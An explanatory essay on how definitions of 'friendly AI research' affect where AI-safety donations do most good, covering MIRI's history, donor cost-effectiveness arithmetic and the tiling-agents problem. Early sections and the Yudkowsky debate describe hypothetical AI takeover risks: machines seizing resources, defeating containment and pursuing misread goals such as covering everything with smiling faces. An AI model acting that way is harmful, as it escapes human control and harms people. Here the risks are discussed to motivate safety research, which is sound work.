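# What counts as "friendly AI research", and how the answer changes where a donation does most good

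## What "friendly AI research" has meant and why donors ask about it

Friendly AI is an older name for an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are safe and good for people; researchers now mostly say "aligned AI". Unfriendly-AI risk is the risk that an advanced AI with other goals causes a permanent catastrophe. Since 2000 a handful of charities, and later universities and companies, have worked to lower that risk, and many depend on donations. The people involved have never agreed on which of their activities count as "friendly AI research". Some reserve the phrase for the technical problem of building a safe system. Others include research into strategy and regulation, and some would add the lobbying and campaigning that turn such research into law. The choice of definition matters to donors because it changes what a gift to "the field" would fund and how much money the field already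 appears to have.

### The risk behind the research

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gave a short account of the risk for general readers. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They described their institutes as the two working most directly on the problem.

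Their account rests on the claim that intelligence and motivation are independent, so a machine can be very good at finding plans and use that skill for any goal. Yet almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and become more capable. Their example is a superintelligent machine given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. More resources would help, so it would have reason to acquire the ones people depend on. It would also predict that people would object, which would make them an obstacle even if the machine didn't hate anyone.

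Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought the change could come suddenly. If computers keep getting cheaper while the right software remains undiscovered, there will be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies of that software as soon as someone finds it (they call this a "computing overhang"). A machine as good as its designers at designing AI could also improve itself, then use each improvement to make the next.

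They doubted that cutting such a machine off from the internet, one obvious remedy, would contain it, because human guards would have to outwit something smarter than themselves. They also pointed out that other, perhaps less cautious, teams would be close behind the careful one, and that governments racing for an advantage would favor speed over safety. Even this brief case for building a Friendly AI therefore includes a political problem, competition between teams and states, as well as the engineering problem of outwitting a smarter machine.

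### From "friendly" to "aligned"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans and pursue goals in the real world. The term referred to behavior, whatever internal design produced it. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run.

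Most of the book is about the design of goal systems, but its last main chapter is about policy. There Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely, so postponing the safety work gains nothing. He thought a ban on AI research would give the lead to a fringe group or a rogue state. He also opposed regulation, because he expected Congress or a committee to enforce whichever guidelines its members found most plausible, and he thought the guidelines he had heard people propose were bad. These arguments about hardware trends, races and regulators concern strategy and governance, so the founding text of the technical field already included some of both.

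Later writers used the phrase in several senses. The forum post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* collected some of them: an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity (the Singularity Institute's web page), AI systems "designed to be of low risk" (a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom), and an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function", meaning a fixed and good ranking of outcomes (a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon). The post warned that switching between the broad and narrow senses could take the place of an argument. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should benefit humanity, and a reader who accepts that may not notice that they have also accepted one particular way of designing it.

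MIRI's bylaws left the matter just as open. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser revised the mission statement in early 2013, and Muehlhauser printed the new wording in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). It gives the charity four purposes:

- to perform research relevant to making smarter-than-human intelligence turn out well;
- to raise awareness of the issue;
- to advise researchers, leaders and laypeople around the world;
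- "as necessary", to build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

The last item was a compromise, because Muehlhauser was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build the thing itself. Only one of the four purposes is research, and the word "technical" does not appear in it. A mathematics workshop and a briefing for ministers would both fit the charter. (In practice MIRI (2013) had just decided to put most of its effort into mathematics, which it thought easier to buy and easier to interest academics in.)

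A year later, reviewing MIRI's technical output in *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that what counts as Friendly AI research is "a matter of debate". For most of the review, he used the term to mean whatever Yudkowsky thought it meant, with the exception of the economics of AI takeoff, the study of how quickly an AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had taken up the mathematician I. J. Good's conjecture that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a smarter one, which could do the same in turn. He identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. Takeoff could be very fast if the returns hold up from one round to the next, but if they shrink quickly, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes.

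Yudkowsky had labeled this open problem number one in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser moved it to a separate review, MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), where he defined strategic research as work to clarify how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Both choices had a reason. A designer needs to know how much time there will be for corrections, but so does a government or a funder, and the question can be studied without designing anything. As a result, MIRI's best-known researcher called his paper Friendly AI research, while MIRI put it in a different category.

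The name changed soon afterwards. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from MIRI found that drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The contributor remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the word, but when another participant asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term became popular in 2018, when a widely read newsletter and then a research forum adopted it.

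The old dispute continued under the new word, "alignment". Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, used "alignment theory" as an umbrella term for all ideas and research on how to build advanced AI with good outcomes. He included the debate over how rapidly an AI might gain capability, which brought the takeoff question back into the field. A definition by outcome is also hard to enforce, because someone who believes that better predictions make an AI turn out well can call work on prediction "alignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that the term was invented for a narrower purpose, to name the hard technical problem of making an AI one can safely trust with a task, and that its several current uses cause important confusions.

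Those uses now differ enough to conflict, so a donor who knows only that their money went to "alignment" knows little about what it did. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals called alignment: an AI that reliably does what its users and developers want, an AI that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and an AI that does not pursue undesirable goals of its own and take control. Reducing a chatbot's false statements serves the first ideal and may serve the second by limiting misinformation. But a researcher who fears takeover may object to the same work because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer.

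### The argument that donors heard

The people most likely to ask these questions came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time and compare charities on that basis. Even if they accepted that AI risk was serious, they wanted to know what a gift would pay for, and that was hard to find out. *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, written by someone who had joined the Singularity Institute in 2011, reports that newly persuaded people often asked first about the technical research agenda, and admits that the institute had not yet explained much of it. Open Philanthropy's record of a conversation about MIRI strategy shows that when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met MIRI's leaders in October 2013, he too wanted to know who was doing what.

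In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser tried to make the case in the movement's own terms, starting from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation. Beckstead argued that humanity could survive for billions of years, so nearly all the good it will ever produce lies ahead, and a small lasting change in the path our descendants take can outweigh any benefit to people alive now. This argument depends on some contestable moral assumptions, including risk neutrality, the view that a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain. Beckstead did not conclude that preventing extinction must come first, since a modest permanent improvement in values or social norms might be much easier to achieve.

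In a footnote, Muehlhauser set out a formal version of his own argument. Beckstead had suggested it to him in correspondence, without necessarily endorsing it. In paraphrase it runs:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future is far more sensitive to how machine intelligence develops than to anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favor of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
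4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favor of doing Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser pointed to Beckstead's dissertation for step 1 and to a book that Bostrom was then finishing for step 2. He illustrated step 2 with a space probe. Suppose people could send only one probe to distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe put them permanently out of reach. Anything done on Earth could then affect those systems only by affecting what went into the probe. A superintelligent machine, with the values its makers had given it, might be our probe. He acknowledged that the premise could be wrong. His example was that curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, who would then steer humanity through the century more wisely, though he did not think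 this likely.

Step 3 follows informally from the two before it, and the conclusion from steps 3 and 4. Step 4 was the one that troubled him. He called it the "most dubious part of the argument" and also the least explored. He named four interventions that might do more than Friendly AI research to improve how machine intelligence develops, and added that there were many others:

- strategy research on AI risk;
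- better technological forecasting;
- improving science in general;
- improving and spreading effective altruism and rationality.

Strategy research and forecasting are research on the problem. Muehlhauser counted them as rivals to step 4, but a reader with a broader definition of "friendly AI research" would count them as support for it.

### Three definitions

Most of the positions people take are versions of one of three. On the narrow definition, only technical work on making AI systems safe counts as friendly AI research. An example is MIRI's 2013 work on "tiling agents", which is about how a program that rewrites its own code can check that the new version will keep the properties its makers wanted.

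The broad research definition adds strategy research (which actions would most reduce the risk), forecasting, and governance research (which rules, institutions and agreements would make AI development safer). Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 MIRI study of how fast software improves, fits this definition but not the narrow one.

The widest definition of "friendly AI research" includes action as well as research. Someone who drafts a bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI, and then persuades legislators to pass it, is doing friendly AI work by this definition. The persuading is advocacy, meaning work to get a policy adopted, whether the audience is lawmakers, companies or the public.

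Muehlhauser and Bostrom drew similar distinctions in 2014 between strategic research, technical research and "raising awareness". Their outreach was meant to bring in money and people, a narrower aim than changing the law. They also listed the expected value of engaging with governments as a question for strategic research, so their scheme counts studying whether to lobby as research, but not lobbying itself.

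Labels also vary between organizations. According to Muehlhauser, MIRI's strategic research was one part of what GiveWell would call "strategic cause selection research" and the Centre for Effective Altruism would call "cause prioritization research". A donor who adds up a field's spending from these labels can easily miss a study or count it twice.

### How donors compare gifts

Four terms come up when donors compare uses of money. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average good done per dollar so far. The two can differ a lot. MIRI credited its years of public outreach with bringing its mission to thousands of people, but cut that outreach in 2013, partly because it doubted that more outreach had high marginal value.

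Its other reason was counterfactual, meaning that it depended on what would have happened without the spending. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun their own outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. If they would have reached the same audience anyway, a dollar for MIRI's outreach changed little. A dollar for Grace's study may have changed more. Yudkowsky's takeoff paper had laid the groundwork, but MIRI still had to commission the study, which is some evidence that nobody else was about to do it.

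Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves, which is hard to know in advance. In April 2013, MIRI brought together 12 researchers for a three-week workshop (only five stayed throughout) to work on as many open problems as they could, partly to learn which were most tractable. Muehlhauser reported that they made the most progress on three. His review of strategy research offered only a pessimistic guess that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get evidence strong enough to double the odds on one important question about the future of AI. Neither figure shows which kind of work reduces the risk more per dollar, since a solved mathematics problem may turn out not to matter and a small shift in the odds could redirect a great deal of money.

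Neglectedness is how little money and labor a problem already receives, compared with its size. If two problems are equally large and tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, a gift of $100,000 raises funding for the first by 1 percent and for the second by 0.1 percent. On this simple reckoning, the gift does ten times as much good if it goes to the first. To apply this calculation to friendly AI research, a donor has to decide whose budgets to count, and the total differs under each of the three definitions.

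## How a definition changes which donation looks best

Step 4 of Muehlhauser's argument is that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence develop better. This is fairly easy to believe on the widest definition, which includes technical work, strategy, governance and campaigning. A critic would have to show that something further afield, such as improving science in general, does more good than the best project in any of these areas. On the narrow definition, the claim is much harder to show, because technical work must also do more good than strategy research, forecasting and lobbying. Widening a category can only help a claim of this kind, because the wider category still contains the best project from the old one and may contain a better one.

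Suppose a donor accepts step 4 with "Friendly AI research" in the broad sense, then funds a mathematics workshop because the argument's conclusion supports Friendly AI research. The donor has switched to the narrow sense partway through. This mistake is easy to make because the MIRI post containing the argument has a broad mission statement but uses the phrase narrowly.

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky went from the general mission to technical work within a few sentences. He said civilization didn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, so MIRI's mission was to do it. His strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems along the way, and to find enough money to fund them. The five-step argument supports this plan only if step 4 is true in the narrow sense, though he may have been right about the plan anyway.

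If "friendly AI research" is defined by its results, as whatever work most reduces the risk, then step 4 is true by definition and doesn't help a donor choose. A donor deciding between a mathematics institute and a lobbying group would still have to find out which one reduces the risk more.

The same switch between definitions can count against the field. Suppose a critic shows that another $1 million for technical work would do little good, perhaps because it already has plenty of money, and concludes that AI safety is a poor use of donations. The critic has used evidence about the narrow field to draw a conclusion about the wide one.

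### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose three lines of work receive all the money spent on reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Technical work gets $200 million a year, strategy and governance research gets $50 million, and advocacy gets $20 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this as a rough law for areas that contain many different problems. He was thinking mainly of research fields, but also mentioned lobbying for a range of related policies.

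A line of work with a budget of x million dollars does k × ln(x) units of good, where k measures how productive the work is. The next million adds about k/x, the slope of the curve at x. Let k be 1 for technical work, 0.3 for strategy and governance research, and 0.2 for advocacy.

| Line of work | Yearly budget ($ million) | k | Good done by the next $1 million | Average good per $1 million so far |
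|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Strategy and governance research | 50 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Advocacy | 20 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

If technical work and advocacy had equal budgets, an extra million would do five times as much good in technical work as in advocacy. But technical work has ten times as much money, so the next million does only half as much good there as in advocacy.

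A donor could also fund a program outside the field, such as one to prevent pandemics, that does 0.0058 units of good per million. A donor who holds the narrow definition would compare this with 0.005 and fund the outside program.

A donor with the widest definition might expect a gift to "the field" to be divided the way existing money is: 74 percent to technical work, 19 percent to strategy and governance research and 7 percent to advocacy. The value of the next million is then (200 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.006 + 20 × 0.010) / 270, or about 0.0056. The rival is again the better choice, but only slightly.

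Another donor with the widest definition instead looks for the best line of work within the field. This donor gives to advocacy because its figure of 0.010 is well above the rival's.

All of these donors have done the arithmetic correctly and agree about every budget and every value of k, but they disagree about where an extra million would go. Whether the field beats the rival depends on that. The same is true under the broad research definition. Money spread across technical work and strategy as it is now yields 1.3/250, or 0.0052, which is less than the rival yields, while a gift to strategy and governance research alone yields 0.006, which is slightly more.

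The choice of definition matters here only because funding is badly divided among the lines of work. With logarithmic returns, the best division of $270 million is in proportion to k, with $180 million for technical work, $54 million for strategy and governance research, and $36 million for advocacy. The next million would then do 0.0056 units of good in every line, and the rival would be the better choice under any definition. So a donor can mostly ignore the dispute over the definition unless they think existing funders have left some lines underfunded.

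The best choice also depends on the size of the gift, because advocacy's advantage shrinks as its budget grows and disappears at about $34.5 million. A $1 million gift is too small for this to matter, but a donor with $50 million could give about $14.5 million to advocacy and a little under $2 million to strategy and governance research. After that, the rival would be the better use of the remaining two thirds, assuming its own returns hold up.

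Neglectedness causes a similar confusion. A donor who sees $270 million going to AI risk may conclude the problem has enough money, even though advocacy receives only $20 million. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring the neglectedness of each solution instead of the whole problem, which would point this donor to advocacy.

*Factoring cost-effectiveness* suggests splitting the calculation in two, which is one way to keep the definition from affecting the answer. A donor first estimates the cost-effectiveness of the whole area, then multiplies it by a "leverage ratio", which is how many times as cost-effective a particular intervention is as the area. On the widest definition, the area is worth 0.0056 and strategy research has a leverage ratio of about 1.08. On the broad research definition, the area is worth 0.0052 and the ratio is about 1.15.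 Both products are about 0.006, so the definition distorts the comparison only if the donor leaves out the leverage ratio.

### The average dollar and the next one

The last column of the table gives each line's average, which counts the first million as achieving nothing and divides the total good done since then by the whole budget. Technical work has a higher average than strategy and governance research (0.026 against 0.023), but the next million does more good in strategy. The average helps to judge whether past donors spent their money well, but it is a poor guide for the next donor because it includes easy early successes that nobody can repeat. The whole field averages 0.026, more than four times the rival's 0.0058, so a donor who compared those two numbers would choose the field even if all the money then went to technical work.

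The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how large the gap can be in a real estimate. It measures one person's effect in "microdooms". Averting one microdoom cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. The post's first model uses logarithmic returns and assumes that 350 people work in the field, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that a field of that size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, the next person to join averts 49 microdooms.

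The second model assumes that the 350 people already in the field are together cutting the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90 percent of the effect. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, which is higher than the 90th percentile (269) and about nine times the median (31).

It would be natural to read 49 and 286 as rival estimates, but the larger number is just 10 points divided by 350 people, which makes it an average. The logarithmic model also implies that the first 350 people removed about 10 points of risk. The two models therefore agree about what the field has done so far and differ in whether they report the average person or the next one. (A third model in the post draws a straight line in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 points of risk. On a straight line the average and the next person are the same, and each averts about 10 microdooms.)

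Donors can also confuse the best opportunity in a category with the category itself. Michael Plant argued in *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* that problems generally cannot be evaluated as a whole, and that judging one problem to deserve priority means judging how cost-effective its best solutions are. On this view, the donor who compared the rival with advocacy asked the right question, unlike the donor who compared it with the field as currently funded.

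I think that's right for a single modest gift. Comparisons between whole fields are still useful to someone choosing which skills to spend years acquiring, or to a funder with more money than the best project can use. Both also need to know about the second-best and third-best projects.

### When the parts depend on each other

The lines of work depend on each other, although the example has so far added up their benefits as if they were independent. A safety method protects nobody if no company uses it, and a law that requires safe systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build them.

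Suppose that safety needs both a working method and its adoption by the developers who matter. If the chance of getting a method in time is 0.4, the chance of adoption is 0.2, and the two are independent, then the chance of safety is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point, to 0.21, adds 0.004 to the chance of safety. Raising the chance of a method by one point, to 0.41, adds 0.002. An improvement in one factor helps only when the other is present, so the same increase does more good on whichever factor is less likely.

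Now suppose that either the method or the policy alone is enough. A method might be so cheap and useful that every developer adopts it voluntarily, or governments might enforce an agreement not to build the dangerous systems. The plan fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of safety is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 0.52. Raising the policy route's chance of success by one percentage point now adds 0.006 to the chance of safety, while doing the same for the method adds 0.008. The order reverses because extra effort on one route matters only when the other fails, and the policy route is more likely to fail.

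These figures are gains per percentage point, and a point of one may cost far more than a point of the other. If both method and adoption are needed, technical work is the better buy when a point of method costs less than half as much as a point of adoption. If either suffices, technical work is the better buy when a point of method costs less than about one and a third times as much. Two donors could agree on every probability and price in this example and still fund different work, because only one of them thinks a good method would spread by itself. The safety methods companies have adopted so far are evidence on that question, but the 0.2 here is invented, like the other numbers in the example.

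Dependence also makes it hard to credit each line with a share of the result. In the both-needed case, removing either the method or adoption loses the whole 0.08. If we credit each line with what would be lost without it, the credits add up to 0.16, twice what the two lines achieved together. The same dependence affects the k values. If lobbyists raised the chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.4, technical research would become twice as valuable even if the research itself did not change.

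### What the example leaves out

Returns may not be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning for the logarithmic rule was that people tend to solve the cheap and easy problems in a field first, so each further success costs more. For example, new drug approvals in the United States have risen in roughly a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially. This fits the rule, though he noted that the loss of easy targets may not be the whole explanation. He expected the rule to fail at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. In one study he cited, the number of first-rate contributors to scientific fields followed a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in new ones.

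AI safety is a young field, so this exception could apply to it. If the budgets and k values stay the same but the next million is worth k divided by the square root of x, technical work yields 0.071, advocacy 0.045, and strategy and governance research 0.042. Changing only the assumption about how quickly opportunities run out moves technical work from last place to first.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* explains why the curve has its shape. It assumes that funders take the best opportunities first, and that the good done per dollar follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few opportunities are far better than the rest. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to total spending raised to the power −1/α, where α measures how quickly opportunities become rarer as they get better. Returns are logarithmic if α is 1 and follow a square root if α is 2.

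The post reports that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, assumed by default that the returns to its grantmaking were logarithmic, but assumed that returns diminish much more slowly for GiveWell's charities, with an exponent of 0.375. Doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar under the first assumption and lowers it by about 23 percent under the second. Cotton-Barratt replied that he still leaned toward his own model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought something like the Pareto model might describe opportunities to fund research, since there could be a lot of mediocre research available, especially once a funder advertises.

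Some projects don't have a smooth curve. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, considered a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort. Nobody can finish it with less than 1,000 units, so the early spending produces nothing by itself. Some campaigns for new laws may be like this. If so, then a small gift is worth a lot if it completes the budget and nothing if the campaign never raises the full amount.

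The k values are guesses, and a small change in some of them would reverse the result. Strategy and governance research beats the rival only while its k stays above 0.29, and the example sets it at 0.3. The result for advocacy is less sensitive, since its k could fall from 0.2 to about 0.12 before the rival looked better.

In some fields, people can estimate k from results. Cotton-Barratt supposed that resources for medical research grow by 3 percent a year while healthy life expectancy rises by 6 months a decade. If the research causes the whole gain, each 3 percent increase in resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety has no comparable data, because nobody can count the catastrophes that research has prevented.

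Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, describes his colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on a safety problem. The model fitted technical projects best because they have clearer feedback. A researcher can check whether a change made a learning system safer, but it is hard to quantify what a study of strategy achieved. A donor who trusts only quantified estimates will therefore lean toward technical work before knowing how valuable it is.

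The example's biggest simplification is probably that it compares categories, while donors fund organizations. *Doing Prioritization Better* points out that causes can overlap and need not cover everything, and many organizations do several kinds of work. If a charity would split the next million equally between advocacy and technical research, the gift is worth 0.0075 in the example, whatever the charity calls its field.

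Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares causes, evaluates funds because many donors give through them. It rates each fund by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the interventions it supports. According to a discussion of *Quant model for AI safety donations*, overhead makes a researcher cost a charity more than their salary, and MIRI budgeted only about half of its 2019 spending for research staff. An estimate based on the good done per researcher can therefore overstate the good done per dollar if it counts only salaries.

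### What drives the answer in a published model

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* is a 2026 forum post by a first-year university student who was choosing a career. The student asked how much money a person would have to give to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as one new safety researcher. The main inputs were:

- a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe;
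- a 5 percent cut in that risk, relative to its current level, for each doubling of all the research done so far;
- 1.7 years of work from the new researcher, after an adjustment for inexperience, out of a field total of about 15,000;
- a 30 percent allowance for replaceability, meaning that 30 percent of the work would not have happened without this person;
- 90 billion people at stake, most of them in future generations;
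- a cost of $4,000 to save one life through GiveWell's charities.

The post values the career at $13.6 million and says that matching it would take gifts averaging $5.1 million a year. Multiplying the listed inputs in the simplest way gives about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million, so the calculator seems to include something the post doesn't explain.

The chance of catastrophe matters most because the yearly figure is proportional to it. Lowering it to 0.38 percent, the median of a group of forecasters with strong track records, reduces the yearly figure to about $2.5 million. In May 2026, the student added a correction saying that the post had wrongly attributed the 0.75 percent estimate to a forecasting group called Samotsvety. The group's actual estimate from 2022 was 25 percent, which is 33 times as high and would raise the yearly figure to roughly $170 million. The student warned that other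 numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what a set of skeptical assumptions implies.

The 5 percent figure has almost no evidence behind it. It came from a forum comment, and the student wrote that nobody has measured the quantity. According to the post, lowering it to 3 percent cuts the answer to $1 million a year, although a proportional model would give about $3 million. The replaceability figure is also a guess. The number of people at stake depends partly on a moral choice about whom to count, and counting only the 8 billion people now alive would shrink the answer by about 90 percent. The model also leaves out the chance that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell, and one reader called this its biggest omission.

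Readers also questioned the comparison with GiveWell. If the model's premises are right, a donation to AI safety would do far more good than one to GiveWell, so someone who accepts them has little reason to compare a safety career with malaria nets. One reader thought that much less than $1 million a year for safety work would do as much good as $5 million for GiveWell's charities. The student had chosen GiveWell to reach people who care about global poverty and doubt that AI is dangerous.

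The definition of the field affects the estimate by changing how many people count as already working in it. The post gives a figure of about 1,100 "researchers", but according to a note, roughly 600 of them are technical staff and 500 are not. In the logarithmic microdoom model, the next person averts about 16 microdooms if the field has 1,100 people and about 29 if it has 600. The narrower definition therefore nearly doubles the estimate without any change in the field itself. The higher estimate is legitimate only if technical staff alone could achieve everything predicted for the whole field, which is the narrow version of step 4 again.

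## The case for counting only technical work

In 2013, the year MIRI turned to technical research, its two leaders, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, defended something close to the narrow version of step 4, giving different reasons. On 27 October, they met three people who doubted the new strategy: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, contains both defenses and the objections to them.

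### Why Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser chose technical work

Yudkowsky's reason was that nobody else was solving the problem. Steinhardt suggested that people would have strong incentives to work on one central part of it, the "meta-utility function" (the rule a system uses to work out what it should value). When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

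Yudkowsky expected ordinary engineering to miss the problem because engineers rely on testing, which works only if the future resembles the tests. An AI that becomes much more intelligent gains options it never had during testing. His example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. The AI looks friendly while making people happy is its only way to do that. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Its goal stayed the same throughout, but the programmers had misunderstood it.

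He also thought that mistaken goals last longer than mistaken beliefs. If a system believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail and it can notice the error, but no failed prediction reveals that a goal is wrong.

Steinhardt and Amodei found the smiling-face failure implausible. They thought a system that brittle would work too badly to be dangerous, and Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but thought an AI could work and still be unsafe. Much of the case for the narrow definition depends on this disagreement. If commercial debugging removes dangerous goals along with other faults, a separate field of technical safety research has little to add. If it doesn't, the field is needed, because campaigners can ask companies to stop but can't tell them what to build instead.

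Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI needed to start making technical progress because no one else would, but he said he had mostly other reasons. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a friendly AI. For example, an almost friendly AI might be worse for people than one that ignores them, and a strategist would want to know how much more effort it takes to get from an almost friendly design to a friendly one. He thought technical problems attracted more intelligent researchers, whom he could then interest in strategy, and he had invited workshop participants to a reading group he was starting on the draft of Bostrom's book. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, had also taken over the strategy research, community building and rationality training that had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

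His last reason was that academics took more interest in technical work. In its strategy for 2013, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its being posted on the institute's blog. Mathematics was also cheap, at about $5,000 for a small workshop. Good strategy research was hard to buy, however much a donor offered, because few people knew enough to contribute and most of the existing analysis had not been clearly written up.

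These are good reasons for one institute to fund mathematics in 2013, but none implies that strategy research is worth less. In two of them, technical work is a way to get better strategy. MIRI also considered further strategy research highly valuable if it was good, and its researcher Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. A donor who relies on Muehlhauser's argument today has to check whether other groups still cover strategy and whether good strategy research is still so hard to buy.

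### How a program could approve its own replacement

The "tiling agents" problem illustrates what technical work meant at MIRI. Yudkowsky thought that each change a system makes to its own code could be a critical failure, because an error in the part that controls later changes could permanently alter the system's purpose. If each rewrite has an independent 1 percent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in 500 rewrites is more than 99 percent. He therefore wanted something like mathematical proof at the core of self-modification, but accepted probabilistic reasoning elsewhere.

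Suppose a program takes an action only after proving, within a fixed set of mathematical rules, that the action is safe. It is now deciding whether to replace itself with a more capable successor that uses the same rules and policy.

1. The successor will consider actions that the first program has never examined, so the first program can't check them one at a time.
2. The first program does know that its successor will act only on a proof. To approve the successor, it needs to show that whenever the rules yield a proof that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
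3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets in the way. It covers any set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such rules can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", they can already prove S.
4. So if the program could establish the principle in step 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Reliable rules can't do this, so the program can't approve its successor this way.

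The program could approve a successor with weaker rules, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker rules, and in the simplest version the chain ends after a fixed number of rewrites. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle". According to MIRI's review of 2013, one possible way around it was a new logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own truth.

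This problem doesn't depend on who builds the AI, when, or under what laws, so a mathematician could work on it without an opinion about any of them. It is also far from how most AI systems are built. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt doubted that logical approaches would scale to human-level AI.

### Research that looks relevant

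In another conversation with Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser said that people work on different parts of a problem when solving it "just for a math journal". He said they could spend all day on something that seemed very close to friendly AI but had no discernible value to it, and that by far the most novel progress had come from people thinking explicitly about friendly AI.

If this is right, a donor can't measure the field by adding up research on related topics. A grant to a logic department might produce excellent theorems about self-reference that don't help anyone build a safe AI. Muehlhauser's version of the narrow definition therefore depends on the researcher's purpose as well as the subject, which makes the field look even smaller and more neglected.

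His evidence was his own impression of a small group. Only 35 researchers came to MIRI's workshops in 2013, and MIRI itself judged what counted as progress. He qualified the claim in his review of that year, writing that outsiders could do much of the research without calling it friendly AI. He had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, including research on voting methods and on machines with adjustable autonomy, though he didn't think it had produced good solutions.

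Steinhardt had a simpler explanation for the lack of outside help. Many academics didn't think decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was relevant to AI safety, and he agreed. He would have directed researchers to other technical problems, such as turning intuitive requirements into formal specifications, finding more flexible ways to verify software, and making tools to interpret what a system has learned.

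Muehlhauser thought that program synthesis, in which software writes other software to meet a formal specification, might be more useful than decision theory. But he noted that program synthesis and program analysis already received far more investment than explicit friendly AI work. So two donors who count only technical work can disagree about how neglected it is if one includes software verification and the other doesn't.

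Later researchers have mostly chosen problems closer to Steinhardt's list. A 2026 forum post, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, counted 104 items on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in a collection of safety papers and blog posts, and 43 on theory and agent foundations, the category closest to MIRI's work in 2013. These counts show what researchers find interesting and publishable, which was also one of Muehlhauser's reasons for choosing mathematics.

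### What technical work includes now

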